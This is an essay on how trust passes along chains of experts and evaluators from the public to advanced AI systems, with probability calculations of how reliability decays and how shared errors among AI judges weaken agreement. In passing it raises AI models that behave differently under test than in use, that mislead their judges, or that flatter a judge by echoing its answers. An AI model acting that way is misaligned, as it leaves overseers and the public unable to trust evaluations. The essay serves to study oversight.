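# Chains of delegated judgment from laypeople to superhuman AI

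## Why laypeople need a chain of judges, and the regress this starts

In a chain of delegated judgment, each party relies on the next party's verdict because it cannot check the matter itself. A patient relies on a family doctor, who relies on a radiologist, who relies on a scanner that a technician calibrated. Philosophers have long studied such chains in work on testimony and expertise, and sociologists in work on trust. Artificial intelligence makes them a pressing practical matter because few people can assess an AI system themselves, and on a growing range of questions the systems are more capable than the people who assess them.

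Suppose a company announces that its new AI model is safe to release. A member of the public cannot check this by using the model for an afternoon, so she relies on a journalist, or on a regulator who has approved the release. The journalist cannot test the model either and turns to a meta-expert, someone who judges who is an expert rather than judging the question itself. In this case the meta-expert is an academic who knows which testing organisations do sound work. The academic names an evaluator, a person or body that tests an AI system and reports the result. The evaluator relies on a test, perhaps several hundred dangerous requests with a rule for scoring the answers. The score is informative only if the model behaves in the test as it will in use. This chain has five links between the public and the AI system, and only the evaluator has examined the model.

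A similar chain forms when people want answers from a model as well as an assessment of it. If a hospital uses the model to read scans, the patient relies on the model as she would on an expert, and also on everyone who approved it for the job.

### Is reliance on experts blind?

In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) noted how many things he believed without having the evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalled because the carburettor needed rebuilding. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. He also doubted that he had the ability to gather it for some of his beliefs. He had struggled unsuccessfully with freshman calculus, and suspected that he could never obtain the evidence for relativity, however long he worked at it.

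Hardwig's analysis needs only two people. A has evidence for a claim, p. B has no such evidence, but has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe p. B has not carried out A's inquiry, may lack the competence to do so, and may not understand A's evidence. Hardwig held that B's belief in p is still rational. Otherwise, he argued, a very large share of the beliefs in any complex culture would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their culture's knowledge grew.

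B's reasons show that A knows what he is talking about, but on Hardwig's account they are not evidence for p, since the case for p is no stronger after B learns about A than it was before. Hardwig concluded that the rational layperson usually defers, because a layperson may raise objections but only people with A's training can judge whether an objection is any good.

In a second paper, published in 1991, he described knowledge that rests on such trust as blind. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) objected that the word seems to rule out any rational justification for trusting an expert. A novice may lack the expert's reasons for a conclusion (R) and still have his own reasons (R*) for thinking that the expert has good ones. For example, a hearer has far more reason to accept a sophisticated mathematical proposition from a passer-by he recognises as a mathematics professor than from a nine-year-old.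 Similarly, a man resting in a parked car with his eyes closed might hear someone describe the passing traffic, then open his eyes and find that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. In both cases, what the hearer learns about the speaker changes what he should believe, even though he hasn't checked the statement itself.

Hardwig and Goldman disagree less than the word "blind" suggests, since the good reasons Hardwig grants to B are very nearly the same as R*. They differ over how much B can find out. Hardwig thought a layperson's questions would expose only the more obvious quacks. Goldman thought novices can sometimes establish that a person is an expert, chiefly from a record of results, though he did not think this was easy.

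Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, would reject a different part of the account, the thesis that B has no evidence, but keep the dependence on experts. This seems right if evidence means whatever should raise B's confidence in p, because learning that a competent and honest person has checked p surely should. But granting that B has evidence does little to reduce B's dependence on A. B's reasons are good only if A's are, and Hardwig said that most of his argument needed only that.

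### What a novice can check

Goldman calls the general difficulty the novice/expert problem. The novice has no opinions in the field, or none that he trusts enough to use, and he lacks the time, money or ability to become an expert before he has to decide. The problem is hardest when two people who both claim expertise contradict each other, because he can't then follow a general policy of believing what people say. Plato raised the question in the *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from a pretender. Scientists can judge one another more easily, since they can compare a colleague's statements with their own views of the subject. The meta-expert may be able to judge the evaluator this way, but the journalist can't.

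An expert's argument usually mixes what Goldman calls esoteric and exoteric statements. Esoteric statements belong to the field of expertise, and a layperson cannot check them with his own knowledge. Exoteric statements are ones he can check. Technical vocabulary makes some esoteric statements hard to assess, but a layperson may also understand a statement and still be unable to assess it. For example, almost nobody can tell whether "The model is safe to release" is true, even though the words are plain.

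A statement can also pass from esoteric to exoteric. In Goldman's example, ordinary people in 2000 could only guess whether an eclipse of the sun would occur in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130, but anyone on the street there that day will know. A novice can use such cases to judge experts by remembering who correctly predicted what he could not have predicted himself. Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, thinks this category is too narrow. A forecaster's claim that "It's going to rain tomorrow" cannot yet be verified, but it isn't esoteric, and someone who claims to be an expert axe-thrower can prove it without stating anything. Nguyen therefore looks more broadly for tests of expertise whose results non-experts can understand.

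Claims of safety fit this scheme awkwardly because they become exoteric mostly by failing. If the released model helps someone cause a disaster, everybody can see that the claim was false, but too late for those who relied on it. A first year without a disaster is only weak evidence that the claim is true.

### How the regress starts

The journalist trusts the evaluator because the meta-expert recommended it, but the meta-expert needs certifying too. She holds a university chair, but the university appointed her on the advice of other specialists, and the journalist knows even less about them.

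Hardwig described the same step in medicine. A patient whose doctor sends him to a cardiologist can ask other physicians in town about the local cardiologists. This adds a layer to the formula, so that B has good reasons to trust C, who has good reasons to trust A about p. The patient may well choose better, but he still relies on experts and has, in Hardwig's words, "only extended and refined this reliance". Each layer also adds a party who may be wrong, and errors accumulate along the chain.

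Ancient sceptics observed that a demand for reasons has only three possible outcomes, and the same is true of a demand for certified judges. The chain of judges stops somewhere, returns to a party already in it, or continues without end.

**The chain can stop** at something that people accept without a further judge, which is called its anchor. Hardwig insisted that a sound chain must end with someone who has the evidence. For a layperson, it is better still if the chain ends in something she can see. Nguyen gives the example of particle physics. An outsider cannot judge its results, but nuclear engineers depend on them, and anyone can see whether reactors work. The outsider therefore has a reason to trust the physicists through the engineers, and then some reason to trust the physicists' rankings of one another. In AI evaluation, a chain stops this way when an evaluator reports that a model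 can repair faulty software and the software's owner watches the repaired program run. Anchors vary greatly in quality, and a famous name that nobody thinks to question is a poor one.

**The chain can become circular.** Some fields have no test that outsiders can read and no ties to a field that has one. Nguyen calls them cognitive islands, places where "You already have to be an expert to find the experts", and suggests morality and aesthetics as likely cases. Academic hiring comes close, according to an account Nguyen takes from the philosopher Elijah Millgram. A dean cannot judge a candidate, so the dean relies on the department. The department's members often count the candidate's peer-reviewed publications instead of judging the work, which leaves the decision to specialists in the candidate's own sub-field. In *Experts*, Grundmann argues that the advice to follow whatever most experts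 agree on is circular, because a layperson must already know who the experts are to use it. A hypothetical example in AI is a test whose makers defend it by citing its agreement with an automated judge, an AI model that grades another model's output, after choosing that judge because it agreed with the test.

Some circular forms of oversight are useful. Lie-Panis (2026) argues in *Julie Lie-Panis on Guarding the Guardians* that the community uses reputation to keep honest the institutions that police everyone else: "The guarded guard the guardians." This presumably requires the community to see a fair amount of what its guardians do, but newspaper readers cannot see whether an evaluator scored a model's answers correctly. Grundmann's own solution is for laypeople to trust science's procedures for selecting its members until they learn, perhaps from journalists, that those procedures have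 broken down. That is a reasonable place to stop the regress, but it leaves much of the watching to journalists, who are themselves laypeople in most of the fields they cover.

**It continues.** No actual chain is infinite, but institutions can keep adding members. In *The Social Control of Impersonal Trust*, the sociologist Susan Shapiro (1987) examined the rules, entry restrictions, policing and insurance-like arrangements that societies use to protect trust between strangers. The people who run these protections must be trusted too, and the protections create new opportunities for abuse. Shapiro found that when they fail, people sometimes respond by conferring even more trust. The same could happen with AI. An evaluator might overlook a dangerous ability, leading a government to set up a body to accredit evaluators. If that body proved lax, parliament might appoint a board to supervise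 it. Each new body would read the reports of the one below, but nobody would have rerun the original test.

### Relaying and vouching

A party in the chain can relay a verdict or vouch for the next party. Relaying means passing on a verdict about the claim itself, and vouching means saying that the next party is competent and honest. A journalist who writes that the model is safe is relaying the evaluator's verdict. The meta-expert who says that the evaluator does careful work is vouching for the evaluator without giving an opinion on the model, just as a doctor can recommend a cardiologist without having a view on what is wrong with the patient's heart.

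Someone who only relays a verdict adds no check of his own. Goldman gives the example of a rumour, which should not become more credible when a second, third and fourth person repeat it if all of them accepted it uncritically. People can also drop a verdict's qualifications when they relay it, so that "refused nearly all of the dangerous requests in our test" reaches the public as "safe".

Vouching requires more, because a person who vouches must be able to judge people in the field. She may have judged an evaluator correctly even if the evaluator is wrong this time. Credentials are a lasting form of vouching. Goldman notes that established authorities certify trainees who have mastered the methods, and accepted the propositions, that the authorities consider fundamental. Authorities who are mistaken about the fundamentals will therefore tend to vouch for people with the same mistake.

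A regulator may both accredit evaluators and announce their findings. The public can then easily mistake an evaluator's accreditation for approval of the model.

### When no human peer is left

Long chains of human experts are common and often work well. Hardwig's best example is a physics paper with 99 authors, which reported a measurement based on 37 events involving short-lived "charmed" particles. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and five groups in different places shared the analysis. Many of the authors would not have known how the team arrived at a given number. But other physicists were competent to criticise each part of the work, and one of the authors expected a rival group to produce a considerably better measurement within three years.

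Those peers matter for honesty as well as accuracy. Hardwig observed that bias and bad faith do limited harm among equals, because colleagues can test an argument on its merits and will catch the culprit. A layperson has to take the argument on trust, and so must worry about the character and interests of the person making it.

Suppose the last source in the chain is an AI system that exceeds every human judge. This will happen question by question, but on each such question only the system has the evidence and can appraise it. The evaluator becomes a layperson too, and relies on the system roughly as the newspaper reader relies on the evaluator. None of the evaluator's human colleagues can check the system's argument for flaws.

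Judging the system by its agreement with human opinion does not solve this. Nguyen points out that a person who measures others against his own views seems unable to recognise anyone as better than himself. Nguyen answers that people can look at how agreement came about. If an adviser keeps producing arguments that a student, on reflection, finds better than his own, the student has reason to rank the adviser above himself. This works as long as the judge can follow the arguments. Other AI systems might replace the missing peers, but then somebody has to vouch for them. Systems built in similar ways may also have shared errors, mistakes that several judges make together, so that their agreement adds less evidence than it seems to.

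Anyone who has to build such a chain, or decide whether to rely on one, can put these questions to it:

- How often does each link pass a false claim, and how often a true one?
- What does each party know about the next one, apart from its verdict?
- If several experts agree, did they reach their views separately?
- Who pays the evaluator and the meta-expert, and what do they lose when they are wrong?
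- Who can withdraw trust from a party that fails, and how quickly does the news reach the public?
- What shows that the test measures safety in use? If an automated judge scored the answers, who checked the judge?
- How far does the AI system exceed its judge in ability, and is the judge's task any easier than the task of misleading the judge?
- How many of the links consist of one AI system judging another?
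- Where does the chain end, and could the member of the public, or someone she has good reason to trust, go and look?

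## Calculating how reliability falls along a chain

If we know how often each link in a chain passes true claims and how often it passes false ones, we can calculate how reliable a verdict is at the end. The first people to try this wanted to know how far to trust reports of distant events. An anonymous essay of 1699, which scholars have traced to the English bishop George Hooper, expressed the answer in money. If each reporter provides five-sixths of certainty, a claim to £1,200 is worth £1,000 on the first reporter's word. If a second reporter heard the story only from the first, the claim is worth five-sixths of that on the second's word, or about £833. Multiplying in this way gives the right answer for only some questions.

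### Laplace's witnesses

The French mathematician Laplace worked out the general case in *On the Probability of Testimonies*, a chapter of the 1820 edition of his treatise on probability. Someone draws one ticket from an urn of n numbered tickets. A witness reports its number to a second person, who reports it to a third, and so on. Each witness has a known veracity, p, the probability that he passes on what he has learned. Otherwise, he names one of the other n − 1 tickets, each with equal probability.

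Let y be the probability that the latest report is correct. When a new witness joins the chain, his report can be correct in two ways. He may repeat a correct previous report, which has probability p × y, or he may depart from an incorrect one and happen to name the true ticket, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − y)/(n − 1). The new value of y is the sum of these two probabilities.

On a yes/no question n is 2, so a witness who departs from the report must state its opposite. The new y is then p × y + (1 − p)(1 − y). Subtracting one half from both sides shows that each witness multiplies the distance between y and one half by (2p − 1). For a chain of r witnesses this gives

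y = 1/2 + 1/2 × (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1) … (2pᵣ − 1).

Suppose every witness has a veracity of 0.9. Each witness then multiplies the difference between the report's chance of being correct and one half by 0.8. That chance is 0.90 after one witness, 0.82 after two, 0.756 after three, 0.705 after four and 0.664 after five.

Laplace gave a much lower figure in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, written for general readers. When a report of an event passes through twenty witnesses, each with a veracity of 9/10, the event's probability falls below 1/8. He compared this loss to the dimming of an object seen through several panes of glass. He multiplied the probabilities, as Hooper did, and 0.9 to the twentieth power is about 0.12. The yes/no formula gives 0.506 for the same witnesses.

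The two results differ because they assume different numbers of wrong answers. Plain multiplication is correct when the urn holds infinitely many tickets, because a witness who garbles a false report then has no chance of stating the true number by accident. A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so a second error cancels the first.

The higher figure is nevertheless less informative. With no prior knowledge, each answer to a yes/no question has a probability of one half, and twenty witnesses have moved that by about half a percentage point. The probability of a particular ticket out of a million starts at one in a million, so a chain that raises it to 12% has conveyed a great deal. Laplace pointed out that in both cases a longer chain brings the probability closer to what it was before anyone testified.

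### Links that make two kinds of error

These witnesses garble true and false reports equally often, but real links seldom do. A newspaper, for example, may be more likely to print a reassurance that the evaluator never gave than to omit one that it did. Each link therefore needs two rates, the rate at which it passes true claims and the rate at which it passes false ones. Its discriminating power is the first rate minus the second. A link that passes 95% of true claims and 10% of false ones has a discriminating power of 0.85. A link that approves everything, or approves at random, has a discriminating power of zero.

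Discriminating powers multiply along a chain. Suppose the verdict so far is favourable with probability T if the claim is true and F if it is false. The next party repeats a favourable verdict with probability a, and turns an unfavourable one into a favourable one with probability b. After that party, the probability of a favourable verdict is b + (a − b)T if the claim is true and b + (a − b)F if it is false. The difference is (a − b)(T − F), which is the party's discriminating power times that of the chain before it.

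The table applies this to a chain in which every link has the same invented rates, 95% and 10%. The likelihood ratio is how many times more often a favourable verdict appears when the claim is true than when it is false. The last column shows how confident a person who started at 50% should be in the claim after hearing a favourable verdict.

| Links | True claims approved | False claims approved | Discriminating power | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the claim is true |
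|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 10% | 0.85 | 9.5 | 90% |
| 2 | 91% | 19% | 0.72 | 4.9 | 83% |
| 3 | 87% | 26% | 0.61 | 3.4 | 77% |
| 4 | 84% | 32% | 0.52 | 2.6 | 73% |
| 10 | 73% | 54% | 0.20 | 1.4 | 58% |

Most of the loss in reliability comes from approving false claims. Over four links, the approval rate for true claims falls by about a tenth, while the rate for false claims more than triples. How confident someone should be in an approved claim also depends on their initial estimate. Someone who initially gave the claim only a 10% chance of being true should raise that to 51% if the approval came through one link, but only to 23% if it came through four.

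Because the powers multiply, a chain also cannot discriminate better than its worst link. If one party has a power of 0.3, money spent on raising another's from 0.95 to 0.99 is mostly wasted. This result has a general version in information theory, which uses the Dobrushin coefficient, the largest difference that a change in a link's input can make to the distribution of its output. For a yes/no link, this is the discriminating power. *Strong data processing inequalities and Φ-Sobolev inequalities for discrete channels* (2014) proves that the coefficient caps the share of information that can get through a link, for a family of information measures. *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks* (2015) derives similar limits for branching networks. Parties further along the chain therefore cannot recover what an earlier link has lost unless they examine the matter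 themselves.

The order of the links does not affect the chain's total power, but it does affect how strongly an approval supports a claim. Suppose a strict party approves 80% of true claims and no false ones, while a lax party approves every true claim and 20% of false ones. Each has a power of 0.8. If the strict party comes first and the lax one relays its verdict, the chain approves 84% of true claims and 20% of false ones, a likelihood ratio of 4.2. If the strict party comes last, the chain approves 80% and 16%, a ratio of 5. The stricter party should therefore come last when a wrong approval is worse than a wrong rejection.

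### Fading foundations

Philosophers reached the same arithmetic while debating whether knowledge needs a foundation. In 1929 the American philosopher Clarence Irving Lewis argued that a probable claim rests on premises that are often only probable themselves, and that this sequence has to end in something certain. Otherwise, he thought, multiplying an endless series of fractions would reduce the original claim's probability to zero. In 1946 he still held that "If anything is to be probable, then something must be certain."

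Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of science, replied that Lewis had left out half of the sum. A claim can be true even if the premise offered for it is false, so the calculation needs a second term for that possibility. Bertrand Russell made the same mistake in a 1948 book and admitted it when Reichenbach wrote to him. Lewis did not concede. He doubted that anyone could prove that an endless series of this kind settles at a value other than zero, and Reichenbach died in 1953 without producing a proof.

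The term Lewis left out is the one that separates Laplace's two cases, since Lewis had in effect treated every question as a draw from an infinite urn. *Fading Foundations* (Atkinson and Peijnenburg 2017) gives the example of a bacterium named Barbara, which reproduces without a partner and so has a single line of ancestors. A bacterium has a certain trait with probability 0.99 if its mother had it and 0.02 if she did not. The probability that Barbara has the trait is therefore 0.02 + 0.97 × the probability that her mother had it. The same equation holds for the mother and the grandmother, so each further generation multiplies an ancestor's influence by 0.97.

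An ancestor ten generations back still makes a large difference to whether Barbara has the trait. Her probability of having it is 0.91 if that ancestor had it and 0.18 if not. At a hundred generations, the two figures are 0.68 and 0.63, and as the number of generations grows without limit, both approach 2/3. If, at every link, the probability of having the trait is α when the parent has it and β when the parent doesn't, the limit is β/(1 − α + β), which here is 0.02/0.03. Atkinson and Peijnenburg call this decline in the first member's influence "fading foundations".

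They take the result to support the view that an infinite chain of reasons can justify a belief. *A Note Concerning Infinite Regresses of Deferred Justification* disputes this, pointing out that anyone who knows the two rates can deduce the 2/3 in a few steps, while every member of the regress still lacks its own justification. The objection seems sound for the bacterium, because the 2/3 is the long-run share of such bacteria that have the trait. Atkinson and Peijnenburg themselves say that the rates provide the contact with the world and have to come from observation. Somebody must therefore have measured them by a method that does not depend on the chain.

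The same result applies to delegated judgment if "the public hears that the model is safe" replaces Barbara's trait and "the model is safe" replaces the first ancestor's. With the rates in the table, the limit is 0.10/0.15, which is also 2/3. At the end of a very long chain of such links, the public would hear that a model is safe two times out of three, whether or not it is. This probability can be calculated precisely, but it depends on how people pass on verdicts and no longer on the model, so a steady approval rate is not a sign that a long chain is working.

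Two experiments with language models found a similar effect in chains that pass on text. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) passed texts along chains of models, each of which produced a new version, and tracked toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length. The texts drifted towards characteristic values, called attractors, which were stronger for toxicity than for length. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), models translated texts back and forth between languages, and longer chains distorted the information more. Neither experiment measured whether a verdict remained correct, so they support the general pattern but don't provide rates for the formula.

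Atkinson and Peijnenburg show that the starting point keeps some influence if the error rates fall quickly enough from one link to the next. In one of their examples, half of that influence remains after infinitely many links. Such links have to come close to strict logical implication. Among institutions, the nearest equivalent is exact copying. Laplace thought that printing slowed the decay of testimony but did not stop it. Publishing an evaluator's full report has a similar benefit, because anyone who reads it avoids the losses that successive summaries would introduce.

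### A chain of vouching

A reader who has the evaluator's report still has to decide whether the evaluator is sound, meaning competent and honest. She needs other people to vouch for the evaluator. Their errors concern the evaluator and not the model, so the calculation has two stages.

Suppose she is 90% sure that a journalist is a sound judge of academics. The journalist vouches for an academic, who vouches for the evaluator. Suppose also that someone recommended by a sound person is sound 90% of the time, and someone recommended by an unsound person is sound 30% of the time. These figures are invented. The academic is then sound with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84, and the evaluator with probability 0.84 × 0.9 + 0.16 × 0.3 = 0.80.

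In the second stage, the evaluator approves the model. As before, a sound evaluator approves 95% of true claims and 10% of false ones. We assume an unsound evaluator approves everything. If the evaluator has an 80% chance of being sound, the overall approval rate is 96% for true claims and 28% for false ones. The likelihood ratio is about 3.4, so a reader who began at 50% should now be about 77% confident, compared with 90% if she had been certain the evaluator was sound. About 70% of the false approvals come from the chance that the evaluator is unsound, so in this example she would gain more from learning about the evaluator than from a better test.

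The result depends heavily on the share of unsound people's recommendations that go to sound people, here 30%, which is the second term that Lewis forgot. Because of it, the reader's confidence is still 75% after ten recommendations instead of two. If unsound people never recommended a sound person, ten recommendations would bring her confidence down to 58%. Goldman worries that mistaken authorities certify trainees who share their mistakes, which is a reason to expect that share to be low in fields with no outside check.

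A longer chain therefore weakens vouching and relaying in different ways. In a long relaying chain, the verdict has little to do with whether the model is safe. In a long vouching chain, the reader's knowledge of the journalist stops mattering, and she trusts the evaluator about as much as she would trust any evaluator that such a chain might recommend. But the evaluator has still examined the model, so its verdict is only one link away from the facts. The calculation assumes that unsafe models are no more likely than safe ones to get unsound evaluators, which may be false if developers can choose their evaluators.

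### Two chains that agree

A second chain can restore some of what the first has lost. If two separate chains each deliver a correct yes/no report with probability y, and their reports agree, Laplace's formula for the probability that both are right is

y² / (y² + (1 − y)²).

A chain of three witnesses, each of veracity 0.9, gives a y of 0.756. If two such chains agree, the probability that their report is true is 0.572/(0.572 + 0.060), or about 0.91. Six witnesses in two chains are therefore only slightly more reliable than a single witness, at 0.90.

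Agreement between two sources is stronger evidence when there are many possible wrong answers. Laplace considered two witnesses, one who tells the truth nine times in ten and one who tells it seven times in ten, who both report that ticket number 2 was drawn from an urn. If the urn held two tickets, the probability that they are right is 21/22. If it held a hundred, the probability is 2079/2080, because two liars who have not conferred will seldom choose the same wrong number. The public therefore learns more when two chains agree that an AI model failed on exactly 37 of 400 requests than when they agree that it is "safe".

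He said all this held only if the veracities were known, errors fell evenly on all the wrong tickets, and the witnesses could not hear one another. He acknowledged that some wrong tickets look more like the true one than others, and that a liar may have a motive for choosing a particular number, but he thought these would be very difficult to put into a formula.

### When errors are shared

It is often hard to tell whether human experts who agree reached their views independently. With AI models, researchers can give several models the same questions and measure how much the models' errors overlap.

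Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for two checkers that accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂. The probability that both accept the same false claim is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. With error rates of 10% and 5%, two independent checkers both accept 0.5% of false claims. If the better checker's errors are all errors of the other one too, the figure is 5%, ten times as high, although neither checker has become less accurate.

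They tested 15 models with publicly available weights on five sets of true and false statements and found that the models' errors had a correlation of about 0.25. If the errors of the two chains of witnesses above had the same correlation, the probability that the chains are right when they agree would be 0.85 instead of 0.91. With a correlation of 1, the second chain would add no information, and the probability would stay at 0.756.

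Using models from different developers did little to reduce shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to label claims true or false based on a model's internal activity. For one type of probe, pairing models from different families cut the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. For another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Error rates varied so much between models that choosing an accurate checker mattered more than choosing an unrelated one.

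Larger panels have the same problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges provided about as much information as 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of about a thousand items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three AI models, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical of people. Some correlation is unavoidable because an unforeseeable event makes all forecasters wrong in the same direction, but that applies to people too.

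The assumption that errors scatter evenly fits the evidence worst. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) reports that when models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. If Laplace's two witnesses in the hundred-ticket case coincided that often when both were wrong, the probability that an answer they agreed on was true would be 0.96, close to the 21/22 of the two-ticket urn. A majority vote of 15 models in the Colombian study was right on 84% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90%. Better models may not solve the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were also more correlated.

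Shared errors do this harm when one party's agreement serves as a check on another, but they do much less harm along a single relaying chain. If every party in a four-link chain misjudged the same 10% of false claims and relayed the rest faithfully, the chain would approve only 10% of false claims, not the 32% in the table, because the later parties would add no mistakes of their own.

### When nobody knows the rates

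All of these formulas need error rates, and measuring an error rate requires knowing which claims were true. Laplace found a way to avoid this requirement for courts. If judges err independently and are all equally reliable, one can calculate their reliability from the share of verdicts that are unanimous. When three judges are unanimous in half of their cases, each is right with probability 0.789, and a new unanimous verdict is right with probability 0.981. But shared errors also produce unanimity, so this calculation would give three judges who always copied one another a reliability of 1.

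Gorbett and colleagues offer a more cautious method that does not assume independence. They give two models pairs of statements of which exactly one can be true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If both models accept both statements, they share at least one error, which can be detected without knowing the right answer. Suppose two models both accept the false statement in ten pairs out of a hundred, and in six of those ten they also both accept the true one. The method detects the shared error in those six pairs. It misses the other four, where both models accept only the false statement, because it cannot distinguish this from agreement on the true one. The method therefore gives a minimum for shared error, which is least useful for models that have learned to be consistent.

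Usually each rate can only be estimated as a range. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each link in the four-link chain passes between 90% and 98% of true claims and between 5% and 20% of false ones. An approval then raises a reader's probability that the claim is true from 50% to 84% at the favourable end of both ranges, but only to 60% at the unfavourable end. Small rates need particular care. In the bacterium example, raising the lower rate from 0.02 to 0.04 moves the long-run probability from 67% to 80%, and it takes a large sample to tell an error rate of 2% from one of 4%.

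## Judging someone who knows more than you do

How often a link passes false claims depends on how much the judge knows compared with the source. A chess master reviewing a beginner's game can point to the losing move and explain why it loses. A beginner reviewing a master's game will find some moves odd but can't tell a blunder from a plan he doesn't understand, so only the master can safely assume that the other player is wrong when they disagree about a move.

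The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans call judging people with less expertise than one's own "downward discrimination". It is one of five meta-expertises, or abilities to judge experts, in their 2007 book *Rethinking Expertise*. Thomas and Buckmaster (2013), in *Expertise and public policy*, a guide for Australian policy makers, explain that external meta-expertises draw on knowledge of people, while internal ones require some knowledge of the subject. According to a reader's notes on the scheme, *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises*, the external ones work in every direction and the internal ones only downward. Connoisseurship and referred expertise count as internal, but people can probably use both to judge upward to some extent.

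| Meta-expertise | What the judge relies on | Example | Does it work upward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ubiquitous discrimination | Ordinary social knowledge | Trusting astronomers over astrologers about the stars | Yes, roughly |
| Local discrimination | Long experience of particular people or institutions | Residents near a nuclear plant who distrust its spokesmen | Yes, mainly about honesty |
| Technical connoisseurship | Experience of judging a craft without practising it | An architect who has never laid tiles but can recommend them | Yes, if quality shows in the product |
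| Downward discrimination | Greater expertise in the same field | A professor marking a student's thesis | No |
| Referred expertise | Expertise in a different field | A physicist running a telescope project | On matters the two fields share |

Ubiquitous discrimination is enough to dismiss the theory that the Moon landings were a hoax. Most people cannot assess the film, but they know how hard it would be to keep such a secret. Local discrimination takes longer to acquire. Thomas and Buckmaster give the example of people living near the Sellafield nuclear plant in north-west England, who had heard many misleading statements about contamination and learned to be wary of new ones.

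These social judgments help separate scientists from astrologers and candid officials from evasive ones, but they are much less useful for deciding which of two competent physicists is right. Physicists also judge one another partly by standing and by impressions from meetings, but *Relativistic Lighthouses* (2014) points out that only another physicist is likely to do this well. Social signs are harder to apply to an AI model than to the company that built it, because a model has no career and no colleagues who have known it for years.

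Connoisseurs can judge the work of people more skilled than themselves because judging and doing are partly separate skills. A music teacher may teach an instrument he cannot play, and the owner of a program may see that it does what she needs even though she could not have written it. But a connoisseur will miss a fault that does not show in the product, such as a security hole.

### Could a fluent outsider referee a physics paper?

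Collins and Evans hold that much of what experts know is never written down, and that newcomers learn it by spending time with practitioners. Someone who has learned a field this way without practising it has interactional expertise. He speaks the field's language fluently and, they argue, can make sound technical judgments in it. Their best-known example is Collins himself, who has studied gravitational wave physicists since 1972 and went to most of their conferences for about ten years from the mid-1990s.

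Collins (2018), in *Are experts right or are they members of expert groups?*, describes two tests of his fluency in gravitational wave physics. Each time, a physicist in the field set technical questions, which Collins and others answered without looking anything up. In the first test, a panel of physicists tried to tell Collins's answers from a real physicist's, and Collins did better than the physicist. In the second, markers graded the answers, and Collins scored nearly as well as the gravitational wave physicists and clearly better than physicists from other fields.

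Collins (2016), in *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, argues that peer review depends on the same ability, since referees have rarely practised exactly what they are judging. *Spot the physicist*, a Physics World review of *Rethinking Expertise*, disagrees. The reviewer thinks a professional physicist from another field would referee a gravitational wave paper better than a sociologist who could pass the test, because the physicist has done physics and knows how to handle mathematics, instruments and data. This is referred expertise, an idea the reviewer complains Collins and Evans left undeveloped.

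Collins beat the physicists from other fields in the second test, but this may not count against the reviewer, because the questions were not like a referee's work. Collins and Evans (2015) acknowledge in *Expertise Revisited I* that Collins passed under rules that banned mathematical questions, and a referee has to look for mistakes in calculations. A fairer trial would give the same flawed papers to fluent outsiders and to physicists from other fields, and count how many flaws each group found.

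Collins's argument in 2000 with Barry Barish, the director of the LIGO gravitational wave project, shows what fluency lets an outsider judge. Barish maintained that LIGO could build its 4-kilometre detectors without more basic research on noise. He said a 40-metre prototype had already reduced noise far enough, and the extra length would provide the remaining sensitivity. Collins, drawing on the views of a disaffected LIGO scientist, asked how the prototype had been set up. It had not used power recycling, a technique the large detectors would need. Barish agreed that power recycling could introduce new noise, but said the noise would be "technical" and not fundamental. Collins had found a real gap in the argument, but judging whether Barish's answer closed it required a physicist.

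A judge can have both kinds of expertise. *Trading Zones Revisited* (2017) describes astrophysicists who joined the gravitational wave community before its first detection, bringing their old expertise and learning the new field's language. Someone like this seems a better referee than either the sociologist or the visiting physicist.

### Measuring a source against your own opinions

Scientists who work in the same field can judge each other more directly. Goldman reports that the philosopher Philip Kitcher calls this process calibration. In direct calibration, a scientist uses her own opinions about the subject to decide how much authority a colleague deserves. In indirect calibration, she uses the opinions of other scientists, whom she has already assessed by direct calibration.

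A novice can do neither, because even indirect calibration has to start from opinions of his own that he trusts.

Many judges are neither novices nor peers, and some arithmetic shows how they would fare. Suppose a judge answers yes/no questions correctly with probability q, a source answers them correctly with probability p, and their errors are independent. They will agree with probability

qp + (1 − q)(1 − p).

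A judge who is right 70% of the time will agree on 68% of questions with a source who is right 95% of the time, and on 58% with a source no better than himself (all the figures here are invented). So in principle he can tell that the first source is better, even though it is also better than he is. A novice who guesses is right half the time, and will agree with every source half the time.

A less accurate judge needs to ask more questions to tell two sources apart. The judge who is right 70% of the time would have to ask each source about 185 questions before the gap between 68% and 58% was twice its standard error. A judge who was right 95% of the time could separate the same two sources with about 24 questions each.

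Shared errors are a worse problem than small samples. Suppose the judge is right on 70% of questions. A source that always gives the judge's own answer is also right on only 70%, but because it agrees with him every time, he would rank it above the source who is right on 95%. Direct calibration therefore rewards flattery, which makes it a poor way to judge an AI system that has learned which answers its judge likes.

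### Do weak performers recognise strong ones?

The psychologist Richard Nisbett said of his colleague Amos Tversky that the faster you noticed he was smarter than you, the smarter you were. Kruger and Dunning tested a version of this idea in *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999). They gave 84 Cornell undergraduates a 20-question grammar test. Students in the bottom quarter scored at the 10th percentile on average, but thought they had scored at the 61st.

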